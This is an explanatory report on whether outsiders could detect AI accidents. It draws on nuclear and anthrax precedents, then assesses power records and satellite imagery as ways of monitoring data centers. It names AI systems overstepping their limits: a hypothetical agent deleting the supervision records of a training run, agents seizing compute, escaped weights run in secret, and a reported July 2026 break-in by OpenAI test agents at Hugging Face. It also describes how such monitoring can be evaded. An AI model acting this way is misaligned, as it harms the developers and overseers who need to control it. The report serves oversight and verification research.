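# Would an AI accident leave signs that outsiders could detect?

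## What made fallout detectable, and what would an AI accident have to give off?

An AI accident is a serious unintended event in the development, testing or use of an artificial intelligence system. Developers do much of this work on computers that only their own staff can inspect, so the public usually depends on them to report what went wrong. Governments have kept quiet about some nuclear accidents, but foreign laboratories found out anyway because radioactive material drifted across a border and reached their instruments. Whether outsiders could detect an AI accident in a similar way depends on what it would give off and who could notice it.

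### Chernobyl, and a cloud that nobody claimed

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no announcement. On 27 April, rain fell over parts of Sweden while the wind blew from the south-east, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. At 7:30 on the morning of 28 April, the operations manager of Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 150 kilometers north of Stockholm, learned that an employee's shoes had set off a portal monitor, a gate that checks workers for radioactive contamination as they pass. Managers first suspected a leak at Forsmark, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, an account by Sweden's geological survey. They sent about 800 people away from the site, although the instruments inside the reactor buildings and at the stacks showed nothing abnormal.

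Sweden took less than a working day to trace the fallout to the Soviet Union. According to the chronology in *Chernobyl* (1986), a report by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, the institute heard from Forsmark at around ten o'clock. Shortly after half past ten, it learned that Studsvik, a research center about 200 kilometers down the coast, also had abnormal readings. Laboratories in Finland and Denmark then reported them too, which a leak at Forsmark could hardly explain. At 12:15 the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of sensitive air samplers to verify bans on nuclear tests. Its analysts took the newest filter from the Stockholm station and measured the proportions of the radioactive isotopes on it (isotopes are variants of an element that differ in mass). From those proportions they concluded that a reactor had failed somewhere.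 A calculation made that morning showed that the air had passed over Ukraine, Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Stockholm. This excluded every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites as candidates, including Chernobyl. The analysts reported this at about 13:00, some 45 minutes after they had heard of the problem.

Swedish investigators had correctly traced the fallout to the Soviet Union, but they had not yet identified Chernobyl as the source. *Monitoring the fallout* (Jensen and Lindhe, 1986) records that they first suspected the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden. That afternoon, air force jets collected samples at altitudes up to 12 kilometers, partly to rule out the possibility that a satellite carrying a nuclear reactor had burned up on re-entry.

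The detection lag, meaning the time between an event and the moment when someone outside the project learns of it, was about two and a half days. The alarm at Forsmark came after some 56 hours, and the list of five sites took another five and a half. Much, but not all, of the lag was the time the cloud took to arrive. Radiation had started to rise on Sunday, 27 April, at some of the 25 permanent stations that the institute had kept since the era of weapons tests, but the institute began to collect their data systematically only on Monday. The instrument that raised the alarm was there to protect Forsmark's workers from the plant's own radiation.

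In 2017 a similar set of instruments detected a release that no operator ever admitted. On 2 October an Italian laboratory told an informal network of European colleagues that it had found ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission, in the air over Milan, and colleagues in three other countries reported the isotope the same day. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues compiled the readings in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019). The readings came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. The highest European value, in Romania, was harmless to health but more than ten thousand times what these laboratories can typically detect. A reactor accident would have released many other isotopes as well, so Masson and his co-authors suspected a plant that reprocesses spent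 fuel, and the spread of the cloud suggested the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak complex. Mayak denied being the source, and Russian officials proposed a satellite's radioactive battery instead, although space organizations knew of no missing satellite. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020), Hopp, Zok and colleagues matched the ruthenium on a filter from Vienna to spent fuel from a Russian reactor type that Mayak routinely reprocesses, and named Mayak as the most likely source. No country had accepted responsibility by then, but Russia's own weather service had reported the isotope in the Urals, so only the source was in dispute.

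### Five conditions

Outsiders could detect these two releases because five conditions held. This list of conditions was drawn up for this report to compare very different kinds of accidents, and it is not established in the nuclear literature.

- Emission: the accident gives something off.
- Travel: the emission gets beyond the reach of whoever would like to hide it.
- Sensor: an instrument or a person is in its path, and somebody looks at the reading.
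- Contrast: the reading stands out from the baseline, which is what a sensor records when nothing unusual is happening.
- Attribution: someone establishes which organization or system caused the effect.

An effect that meets the contrast condition is a signature, meaning that observers can measure it and tell it apart from the effects of ordinary activity. How large the effect must be depends on the baseline. Laboratories do not normally find any ruthenium-106 in the air, so a trace of it is enough. Outdoor radiation is always present and varies from place to place, so it takes more than a trace to stand out. After Chernobyl, the radiation level rose about a hundredfold near the town of Gävle, where rain had washed fallout from the air, and tenfold at the station in Umeå, while some other Swedish stations registered no detectable increase. If the weather had stayed dry and the wind had blown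 elsewhere that weekend, the same explosion would have raised radiation levels in Sweden by less.

After the explosion, the Soviet government could not recall the cloud or alter the isotopes on a Swedish filter. In other kinds of accident, the people responsible keep control of some of the evidence, and the outcome can be quite different.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Seven years before Chernobyl, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran that way for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026). *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths. Until the Soviet Union dissolved, its officials attributed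 the deaths to meat from infected animals.

The accident did release spores, though perhaps very few. Meselson and his co-authors estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, while American intelligence analysts consistently estimated kilograms. The spores killed people up to 4 kilometers away and sheep up to 50 kilometers away, but the accident happened in the middle of Russia, far from any border. The release therefore failed the travel condition, and it also failed the sensor condition because no foreign instrument was in the spores' path. The evidence was in the victims, and the state controlled it because the KGB confiscated the hospital records and the city was closed to foreigners.

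Word of the leak got out through people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés, which published it in October 1979, six months after the leak. The report was short, gave no details and put the deaths in the thousands. As further reports appeared, American analysts went back to their satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the defense minister. Until the émigrés talked, nobody had known which images to re-examine.

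Those signs fitted an accident at the compound, but they did not rule out an ordinary epidemic, so the contrast condition failed here too. Anthrax had been endemic among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution. Veterinarians had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people, as one would expect if meat was the source. Deaths also continued for nearly two months. American analysts believed that inhaled anthrax kills soon after exposure, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten contaminated beef, which conceded part of the Soviet account. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who would later lead the field study, reviewed the intelligence at the CIA's request and was not persuaded that there had been an accident. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about the disease.

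The evidence that settled the matter came from inside Russia, and only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party at the time of the outbreak, said that the KGB had admitted a military cause. The pathologists who had performed the autopsies, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993), reported in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* that all 42 bodies had lesions characteristic of inhaled anthrax. Meselson was by now allowed into the city, and he and his colleagues used a list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to establish where each patient had been in the first week of April 1979.

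The resulting map is the strongest part of the case. Of the 66 patients whose whereabouts the team could establish, 60 had been in a narrow strip that ran 4 kilometers from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Six villages with infected livestock lay farther along the same line. Five patients who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area had attended military reserve classes there that began on Monday, 2 April. The wind blew along the line from early morning until evening that day, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of the weather reports for the rest of the month. The later deaths were consistent with exposure on 2 April, since experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can stay viable in the lungs for many weeks.

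The wind record came from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, but outsiders had lacked the list of names and addresses to compare with it. Attribution therefore took about thirteen years, whereas a first list of suspects at Forsmark took five and a half hours. Even then the argument continued, and as late as 1998 a general in the Russian defense ministry was still dismissing the story in a newspaper interview.

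### How much a sign is worth

Some of the evidence from Sverdlovsk was far more informative than the rest. The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if an accident happened than if it did not. Dead sheep somewhere south of the city had a ratio not far from one, because anthrax was endemic in the region and some sheep would be expected to die whether or not there was an accident. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 reported that he had seen nothing extraordinary, and Wampler and Blanton note that this added to Meselson's doubts. It probably should not have added much, because the city had 1.2 million inhabitants and most of the victims came from one strip of it. A foreign academic could easily have noticed nothing even if there had been an accident.

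The autopsy findings were much more likely after an airborne leak than after an outbreak from bad meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* points out that natural anthrax in humans is almost always a skin disease, and bad meat is very unlikely to cause dozens of cases in the lungs. The map of where the victims spent their days was even stronger evidence of a leak, because food poisoning would not explain why nearly all of them were in a strip parallel to the wind of 2 April.

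A reading can be far above its baseline and still have a modest likelihood ratio for an accident if harmless events raise it just as often. The baseline has to include the instrument's normal variation and these harmless events, which an observer who has watched a site for only a few quiet weeks does not yet know. Even when the ratio is high, an accident can remain improbable if accidents are rare enough.

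The measure also applies when outsiders detect nothing. A major release of ruthenium to the east would almost certainly show up on filters across Europe, so a week of clean filters is good evidence that there was none. But if an accident would give off nothing, outsiders are equally likely to detect nothing whether or not one happened. The likelihood ratio is then one, so the lack of a signal isn't evidence either way.

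### Three kinds of AI accident

What outsiders could detect of an AI accident depends on where its effects end up. The accident releases no substance, and no law of physics links a particular software fault to a particular trace outside the building.

In a contained accident, the direct effects stay inside the developer's own systems. Suppose a company is testing an agent, an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, and the agent deletes the records that engineers use to supervise a training run. The engineers halt the run, restore the files from a backup and tell nobody. An outsider could at most observe a by-product, such as a fall in the building's electricity use while the run is down. Several conditions for detection are easy to meet in principle, because the power line leaves the site, a utility meters it, and the building's owner is usually known.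 But companies also halt training runs for repairs or changes of plan, and the meter registers the same fall, so the reading would not distinguish an accident from a routine pause.

Someone watching a data center knows the location from the start but may never learn what happened there, whereas the Swedish analysts in Stockholm knew almost at once what kind of event had occurred and took longer to locate it. If the engineers do not halt the run, perhaps because they have not noticed the fault themselves, even the by-product is missing and the emission condition fails completely. Sverdlovsk is the better precedent for an accident of this kind, because the organization responsible holds the records and the first report may well come from someone who was there.

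In an escaped accident, a system's actions or its weights reach computers outside the project. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Escaped accidents meet the emission and travel conditions by definition. The likely sensors are the logs of the computers that the agent reaches, which belong to someone other than the developer. Like the Swedish gamma stations on that Sunday, these logs can record a signal without anyone reading it. Contrast varies widely. Criminals and automated scanners constantly probe machines on the internet, so one more failed login is very weak evidence, while thousands of coordinated actions within a few hours are much stronger evidence.

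If an AI accident spread beyond the developer's systems, outsiders could in principle trace it to its source, but they would have no equivalent of the isotope ratios used to trace fallout. The reactor's fuel and history determine the composition of fallout, and no operator can change it once the material is in the air. An AI agent's traffic can arrive through a rented server, and the agent may use the same tools as a human intruder. Copied weights are even harder to trace. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice anything missing, and a copy that nobody runs gives off no further signal after the transfer.

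In a released-model accident, the fault is in a model that the public can use. For example, an update to a coding assistant might cause it to write a subtle security hole into programs of one particular type. The company distributes the emission, in the form of answers, to everyone who uses the product. The users are the sensors, and the product's name identifies the company, though it is harder to tell from outside whether the fault was an accident or a decision. Contrast is again the doubtful condition, because coding assistants make mistakes anyway. A rate of security holes clearly above the previous version's would be much stronger evidence than a single hole, but each user sees only a handful of answers, so somebody has to pool them, as the European laboratories pooled their filter readings in October 2017.

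A fault can change from one kind of accident to another. A flaw that enters a model during training is a contained accident until the company releases the model or an agent built on it reaches someone else's computers. Until then, outsiders have only by-products as evidence.

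## Would a data center's power draw show that something had gone wrong?

An accident that changed a data center's electricity use would show up in the utility's records, whether or not the company reported it. But the meter measures only how much power the equipment uses, and many AI accidents wouldn't change that.

### What determines the load

Most of the power goes to the chips that do the calculations, usually graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. In the computing clusters that *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examined, GPUs took about two thirds of the power of the servers that held them. An idle GPU still drew about 60 watts, while the busiest drew more than 400. Cooling and electrical losses add to the total, and a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, according to *Introducing the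 Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a guide by the research organization Epoch AI to its database of large sites.

A data center's power draw depends on how many chips it has and how busy they are, and hardly at all on the purpose of the work. A chip draws much the same power whether an agent is using it to repair a program or to delete the records of a training run.

The thousands of chips that train a large model are busy and idle at the same times. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle using data from Microsoft's clusters. Each chip processes its share of a batch of training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all start the next round with the same weights, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. They draw close to their maximum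 power while they calculate and can fall close to idle power while they wait. A cycle lasts from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

Meta's engineers reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a data center's power use changed by tens of megawatts in an instant when the chips training a model paused together to exchange results or save a copy of the model. The same happened when a whole training job started or shut down. Choukse and her co-authors expect swings of up to hundreds of megawatts from larger jobs. They warn that swings that repeat at the natural frequency of a turbine shaft or a long transmission line can damage equipment and even make lights flicker. An observer with a sensor on the local grid might be able to tell from the rhythm of these swings that a site was training a model.

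Operators have good reason to remove the rhythm, and they have three ways of doing it:

- Software can give waiting chips pointless calculations. Meta's engineers did this, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*.
- Nvidia's GB200 chips have a power floor, a minimum that they keep drawing while they wait. When Choukse and her colleagues simulated a floor of 90 percent of maximum power on a real training record, energy use rose by 10.5 percent.
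- Batteries in the server racks can charge while the chips wait and discharge while they calculate.

Smoothing also hides information from anyone watching the meter. The GB200 has a setting called stop delay, which holds a chip at its power floor for a set time after its work ends, and another setting that limits how fast the power may then fall. From outside, a halted training run would appear as a late, gradual decline in power, and a very short halt might not appear at all. A halt of several hours would still show, unless the operator paid for hours of wasted electricity.

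### What each kind of accident would change

A contained accident usually leaves the load as it was until the engineers respond. Agents that took over computing capacity for their own purposes might be an exception, and an example shows how much they could add. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose that misbehaving agents occupy 1,000 of them:

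- 237 MW ÷ 199,000 = about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent
- 1,000 × 1.2 kilowatts = 1.2 MW
- 1.2 MW ÷ 237 MW = about 0.5 percent of the load

Epoch AI derived the figures in this calculation from satellite images, regulatory filings and the efficiency of the chips it thinks Google uses, so they could be quite inaccurate. The calculation also assumes that every chip draws an average amount of power. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in the two older buildings and 0.7 in the third, so the agents' share of the site's power could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. If the site was running at half its capacity, the share would double. Including cooling would make little difference, because it would raise both the agents' load (to about 1.5 MW) and the site's (to about 308 MW).

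The most important assumption is that the 1,000 H100-equivalents would otherwise have been switched off. Idle chips would already have been drawing some power, and if the chips had been answering customers' questions, the load would hardly change when the agents took over. Agents could also share chips with other work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded how much power a mid-sized language model used as it answered more and more prompts at once. Power rose until about 325 prompts and then leveled off at 2.8 kilowatts, so further prompts made the job longer without raising the power. Extra agents on servers that are already busy would likewise add very little power.

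Even the full 0.5 percent would be hard to detect. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent over the course of a day because midday heat affected how fast the chips could work. If a site's power draw varies by a similar amount, that variation would hide the agents' share.

An AI that escaped would add little to the power draw at the developer's site, since breaking into someone else's computer takes no unusual amount of electricity. If the weights got out and somebody ran a copy, the extra load would appear at another building, which observers would first have to find. An accident involving a released model would also be hard to see in the power draw, because a faulty answer takes about as much power as a good one. The load might fall if the company withdrew the model, but by then its customers would know that something had happened.

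### A sudden drop

An emergency shutdown is much easier to see. If a developer stopped a large training run because it had lost control of a model, the data center's power draw could fall by tens or hundreds of megawatts. That drop would be large enough to detect, but many harmless events also make power draw fall.

Hardware failures are the most frequent cause of drops in power draw. Meta counted 466 interruptions to its Llama 3 training run over 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update software, and attributed about 78 percent of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run used about 16,000 GPUs, and a single failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. An outsider who treated every resulting drop in power as a possible accident would have had eight or nine alarms a day.

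The length of a power drop would rule out most of these. The run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average. A drop that lasts all day is probably not caused by a failed chip, but it could still be caused by extended maintenance or the normal end of a training run.

A drop in power draw could also mean that a utility had asked the data center to use less. Google reduced the power use of its machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024 under an arrangement with Omaha's public utility, according to the company's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. Google's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* announced that the company had since written 1,000 MW of such reductions into its contracts with several American utilities. Anyone watching for accidents at Google's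 Omaha site would need to know when the utility had asked for a reduction.

Faults on the grid have caused the largest drops. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the loss to the data centers' own equipment, which disconnected them from the grid and switched them to backup power. Some of that equipment counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, kept the data centers on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. As a result, about 1,260 MW did not return for hours.

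The same region had another drop of about 1,500 MW in February 2025, and a much larger one at 07:56 on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026) reported on the July event for PJM, which runs the region's grid, in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. A conductor had pulled free from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. About 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power in two waves roughly a minute apart. The first wave pushed the voltage too high, which caused the second. The load was back on the grid within 30 minutes.

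During drops like these, backup systems are meant to keep the computers running, so the meter can show a collapse in demand while a training run continues. The 2026 event could also have caused a false alarm. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month, and an observer expecting an emergency shutdown might have mistaken the drop for one. Someone with the grid's records could have ruled that out, because a line had failed and many sites had dropped off almost together. A drop at one site with no fault nearby would be more suspicious.

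A long, unexplained drop in power draw would still be weak evidence of an accident. Suppose a site has six such drops a year for ordinary reasons and one emergency shutdown in ten years. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has published real ones. Even if the emergency shutdown also caused a long drop, it would be one of 61 over the ten years, so the chance that any given drop was an emergency would be less than 2 percent.

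OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026 could provide a real test, which would require load records for the right sites from before and during each pause. It is still unclear whether the pauses changed the load at any site. They may not have, because a company that pauses training can use the same chips to serve its customers.

### Who can see the load?

The data center's operator has the best information. Choukse and her colleagues describe chips that report their own power use every 1 to 100 milliseconds, although the fastest readings are less reliable. The operator also knows what each chip is working on, which no electricity meter can show.

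The utility and the grid operator also have records of power use. For the 2026 event, Wharton's presentation gives the load of PJM's whole region at intervals of seconds, and the local utility, Dominion, timed the individual switching operations to the second. Utilities routinely compare a customer's planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and they have a reason to look at the record because they may charge penalties for large deviations. But they want to know whether the customer is keeping to its schedule and whether the grid is stable. They have no particular reason to ask whether an AI model has misbehaved.

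Even with detailed records, outsiders may need the owner's help to explain a drop in power draw. NERC had measured the voltage dips of July 2024 to the millisecond, but it had to talk to the data centers' owners to learn how the facilities had responded. It published its review six months after the dips. PJM and Dominion presented their first findings on the 2026 event after 15 days.

New rules may give grid authorities better information. PJM noted that, as of August 2026, data centers were not subject to NERC's reliability standards. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for them by the end of the year. NERC's draft rules would require the owners and operators of computing sites of 50 MW or more to register if they connect to a high-voltage line. Grid planners would also have to specify the data they need on how these sites disconnect and recover.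 That would make it easier to recognize when a drop in power draw has an innocent electrical cause, but the drafts do not cover what the computers are calculating.

The public mostly sees regional totals, and a single site is a tiny part of them. PJM's load just before the 2026 event was almost 100,000 MW, so a complete shutdown of a site as large as Google's in Omaha would have reduced it by about 0.3 percent.

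A foreign observer could also measure the grid's frequency, which is normally about 60 hertz in North America and rises when demand suddenly falls. The frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so it can be measured from any wall socket. It peaked at 60.047 hertz in the July 2024 event and at 60.092 hertz in the July 2026 event. Scaling down from those events gives a rise of less than 0.01 hertz for the shutdown of a site like Omaha. Ordinary mismatches between supply and demand cause changes of that size, and the reading would not show where demand had fallen.

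To watch one site, a foreign government would need better access. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others. They suggest that a state could steal grid data or use devices that measure activity on the grid, but caution that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more pessimistic and treat power monitoring as requiring the utility's cooperation. Both papers are about enforcing treaties by finding a forbidden data center or training run, which may operate for months. An emergency shutdown might last only a few hours, so a spy would need a continuous record of that one site, and a stolen monthly total would probably be useless.

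### Finding a site that nobody has declared

If someone copied a model's weights and ran them in secret, investigators would have to pick out the building from all other electricity customers. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well power records would work for this. Unlike most offices and shops, a data center draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do many other businesses.

| Continuous load | Approximate computing capacity | What else draws a similar load |
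|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 H100-equivalents | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 100 H100-equivalents | Mid-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations |

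A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 MW, and fairly few data centers are that large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, ranging up to 500 MW. Mining sites are particularly hard to tell from AI sites by their load because both are full of chips that run all day.

Smaller data centers are much harder to find. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers are above 0.1 MW, and a load of that size would not stand out among the millions of businesses in the United States. The 1,000 H100-equivalents in the Omaha example would be barely noticeable inside Google's data center, and in a building of their own, their power draw could look like that of a supermarket or a hotel.

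These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide. An operator who generates electricity on site can avoid leaving a utility record, however large the data center is. Wasil and his colleagues also point out that an operator could put a data center inside a power plant, where its consumption would be easier to disguise.

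## What can satellite images reveal about an AI project?

A satellite can photograph a data center without permission from the owner or the host country, so foreign observers who cannot get electricity records can still get images. The images show where the large sites are, how construction is going and roughly how many chips a building could hold. They show much less about whether the chips are in use, and nothing about what software is running on them.

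### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization builds its public database of large AI data centers. Researchers usually start by looking for an approximate location in company announcements, news stories and social media posts, and then examine images of the area. For example, they learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. In images of Madison County, they found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, and the buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

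The researchers recognize a modern AI data center by a combination of equipment outside the building: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Size alone isn't enough to identify one, because warehouses and factories can be just as large.

Analysts can date the construction by comparing images from different months. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels 10 meters across, which is detailed enough to see when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Analysts can also use a series of images to check an owner's claims. In April 2025 Khazna, which was building a 100 MW data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An imagery analyst checked this for the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite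 Imagery*. An image taken less than three weeks before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and the analyst judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. She acknowledged that Khazna might have meant something different by "steel structures".

Estimating a site's computing capacity takes much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and count and measure the fans. They have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it converts these features into the amount of heat that each unit can remove. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the building can use:

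- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total power = IT power × peak power overhead

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The peak power overhead covers everything else that uses electricity, including the cooling itself. Epoch AI normally sets this overhead at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

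One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW in the model, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW under the industry's standard conversions.

The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server and the network. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1 kilowatt each. Epoch AI's standard multiplier for chips from makers other than Nvidia is 1.74, so each chip accounts for 1.74 kilowatts and the site could hold about 57,000 of them. The researchers often do not know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the company is thought to own and when the building opened. A wrong guess could matter a great deal, because newer chips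 do more work for the same power.

The power estimates have wide margins too. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this is a lenient test. It also estimates that its figure for IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 70 to 140 MW.

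Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

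Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database is more likely to miss sites below 100 MW, which together could have a significant amount of computing capacity.

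### Signs that a site is running

A building has the same number of cooling fans whether its computers are busy or switched off, so observers need other evidence that it is in use. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes an image of a Meta data center in which cars are parked at the entrances and many of the cooling fans have colored streaks. It treats the cars and streaks together as strong evidence that two of the buildings are operating. The streaks appear because satellite cameras generally record different colors a moment apart, and a turning blade moves in the meantime.

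The Federation of American Scientists gives less weight to vehicles, which show only that staff are probably on site. Turning fans are better evidence that a site is operating, since there is little reason to cool an empty hall, although engineers would also run the fans to test a new building. The Federation also notes that analysts cannot determine a fan's speed from an image, so turning fans do not show how heavily a site is being used.

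Thermal cameras can detect the heat from cooling units and transformers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a data center in use may stand out because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. A thermal survey can also show that a site isn't running. SynMax, a company that monitors construction projects, flew a drone over a 50 MW building in Vineland with a reported startup date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but they were all cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating.

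Unlike drones, satellites do not have to fly close to a site. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu claims that thermal images from orbit, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, can reveal which transformers and cooling units are under load and when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before an announcement. The company sells these images to investors, and it gives no error rates or comparison with a site's actual power use. It published the claims in January 2026, more than two months before it launched its second satellite, HotSat-2. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Texas. A thermal image might well show that such a site is operating, but like a power record, it would not distinguish AI from bitcoin mining.

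The temperature of the surrounding land is even less informative. According to the Uptime Institute, a team led from the University of Cambridge used satellite data to estimate that data centers warm their surroundings by 2°C on average. Critics in Fortune (2026) say much of this warming comes from putting any building on open land. If they are right, much of it would remain with the computers off.

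### Size and detection

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well satellites could find an undeclared data center. Detection depends mostly on the center's cooling equipment, which is distinctive at a large site and ordinary at a small one.

| Computing capacity | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones |
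| 1,000 H100-equivalents (about 1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents (about 0.1 MW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers would look out of place there. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size are mostly detectable if the owner doesn't try to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They think observers could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

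Their 10 MW threshold relies on one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and they describe their range for hidden sites as very uncertain. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

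A program that finds every data center can still be impractical if it also flags many ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, of which ten are undeclared data centers. If the program finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, investigators will have about 1,010 buildings to check. The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic, and warns that even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find without already knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence.

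### Underwater data centers

A data center on the seabed would be especially hard to detect by satellite, because a camera overhead could not see it. Some small ones have been built. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could secretly run one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 150 to 200 MW.

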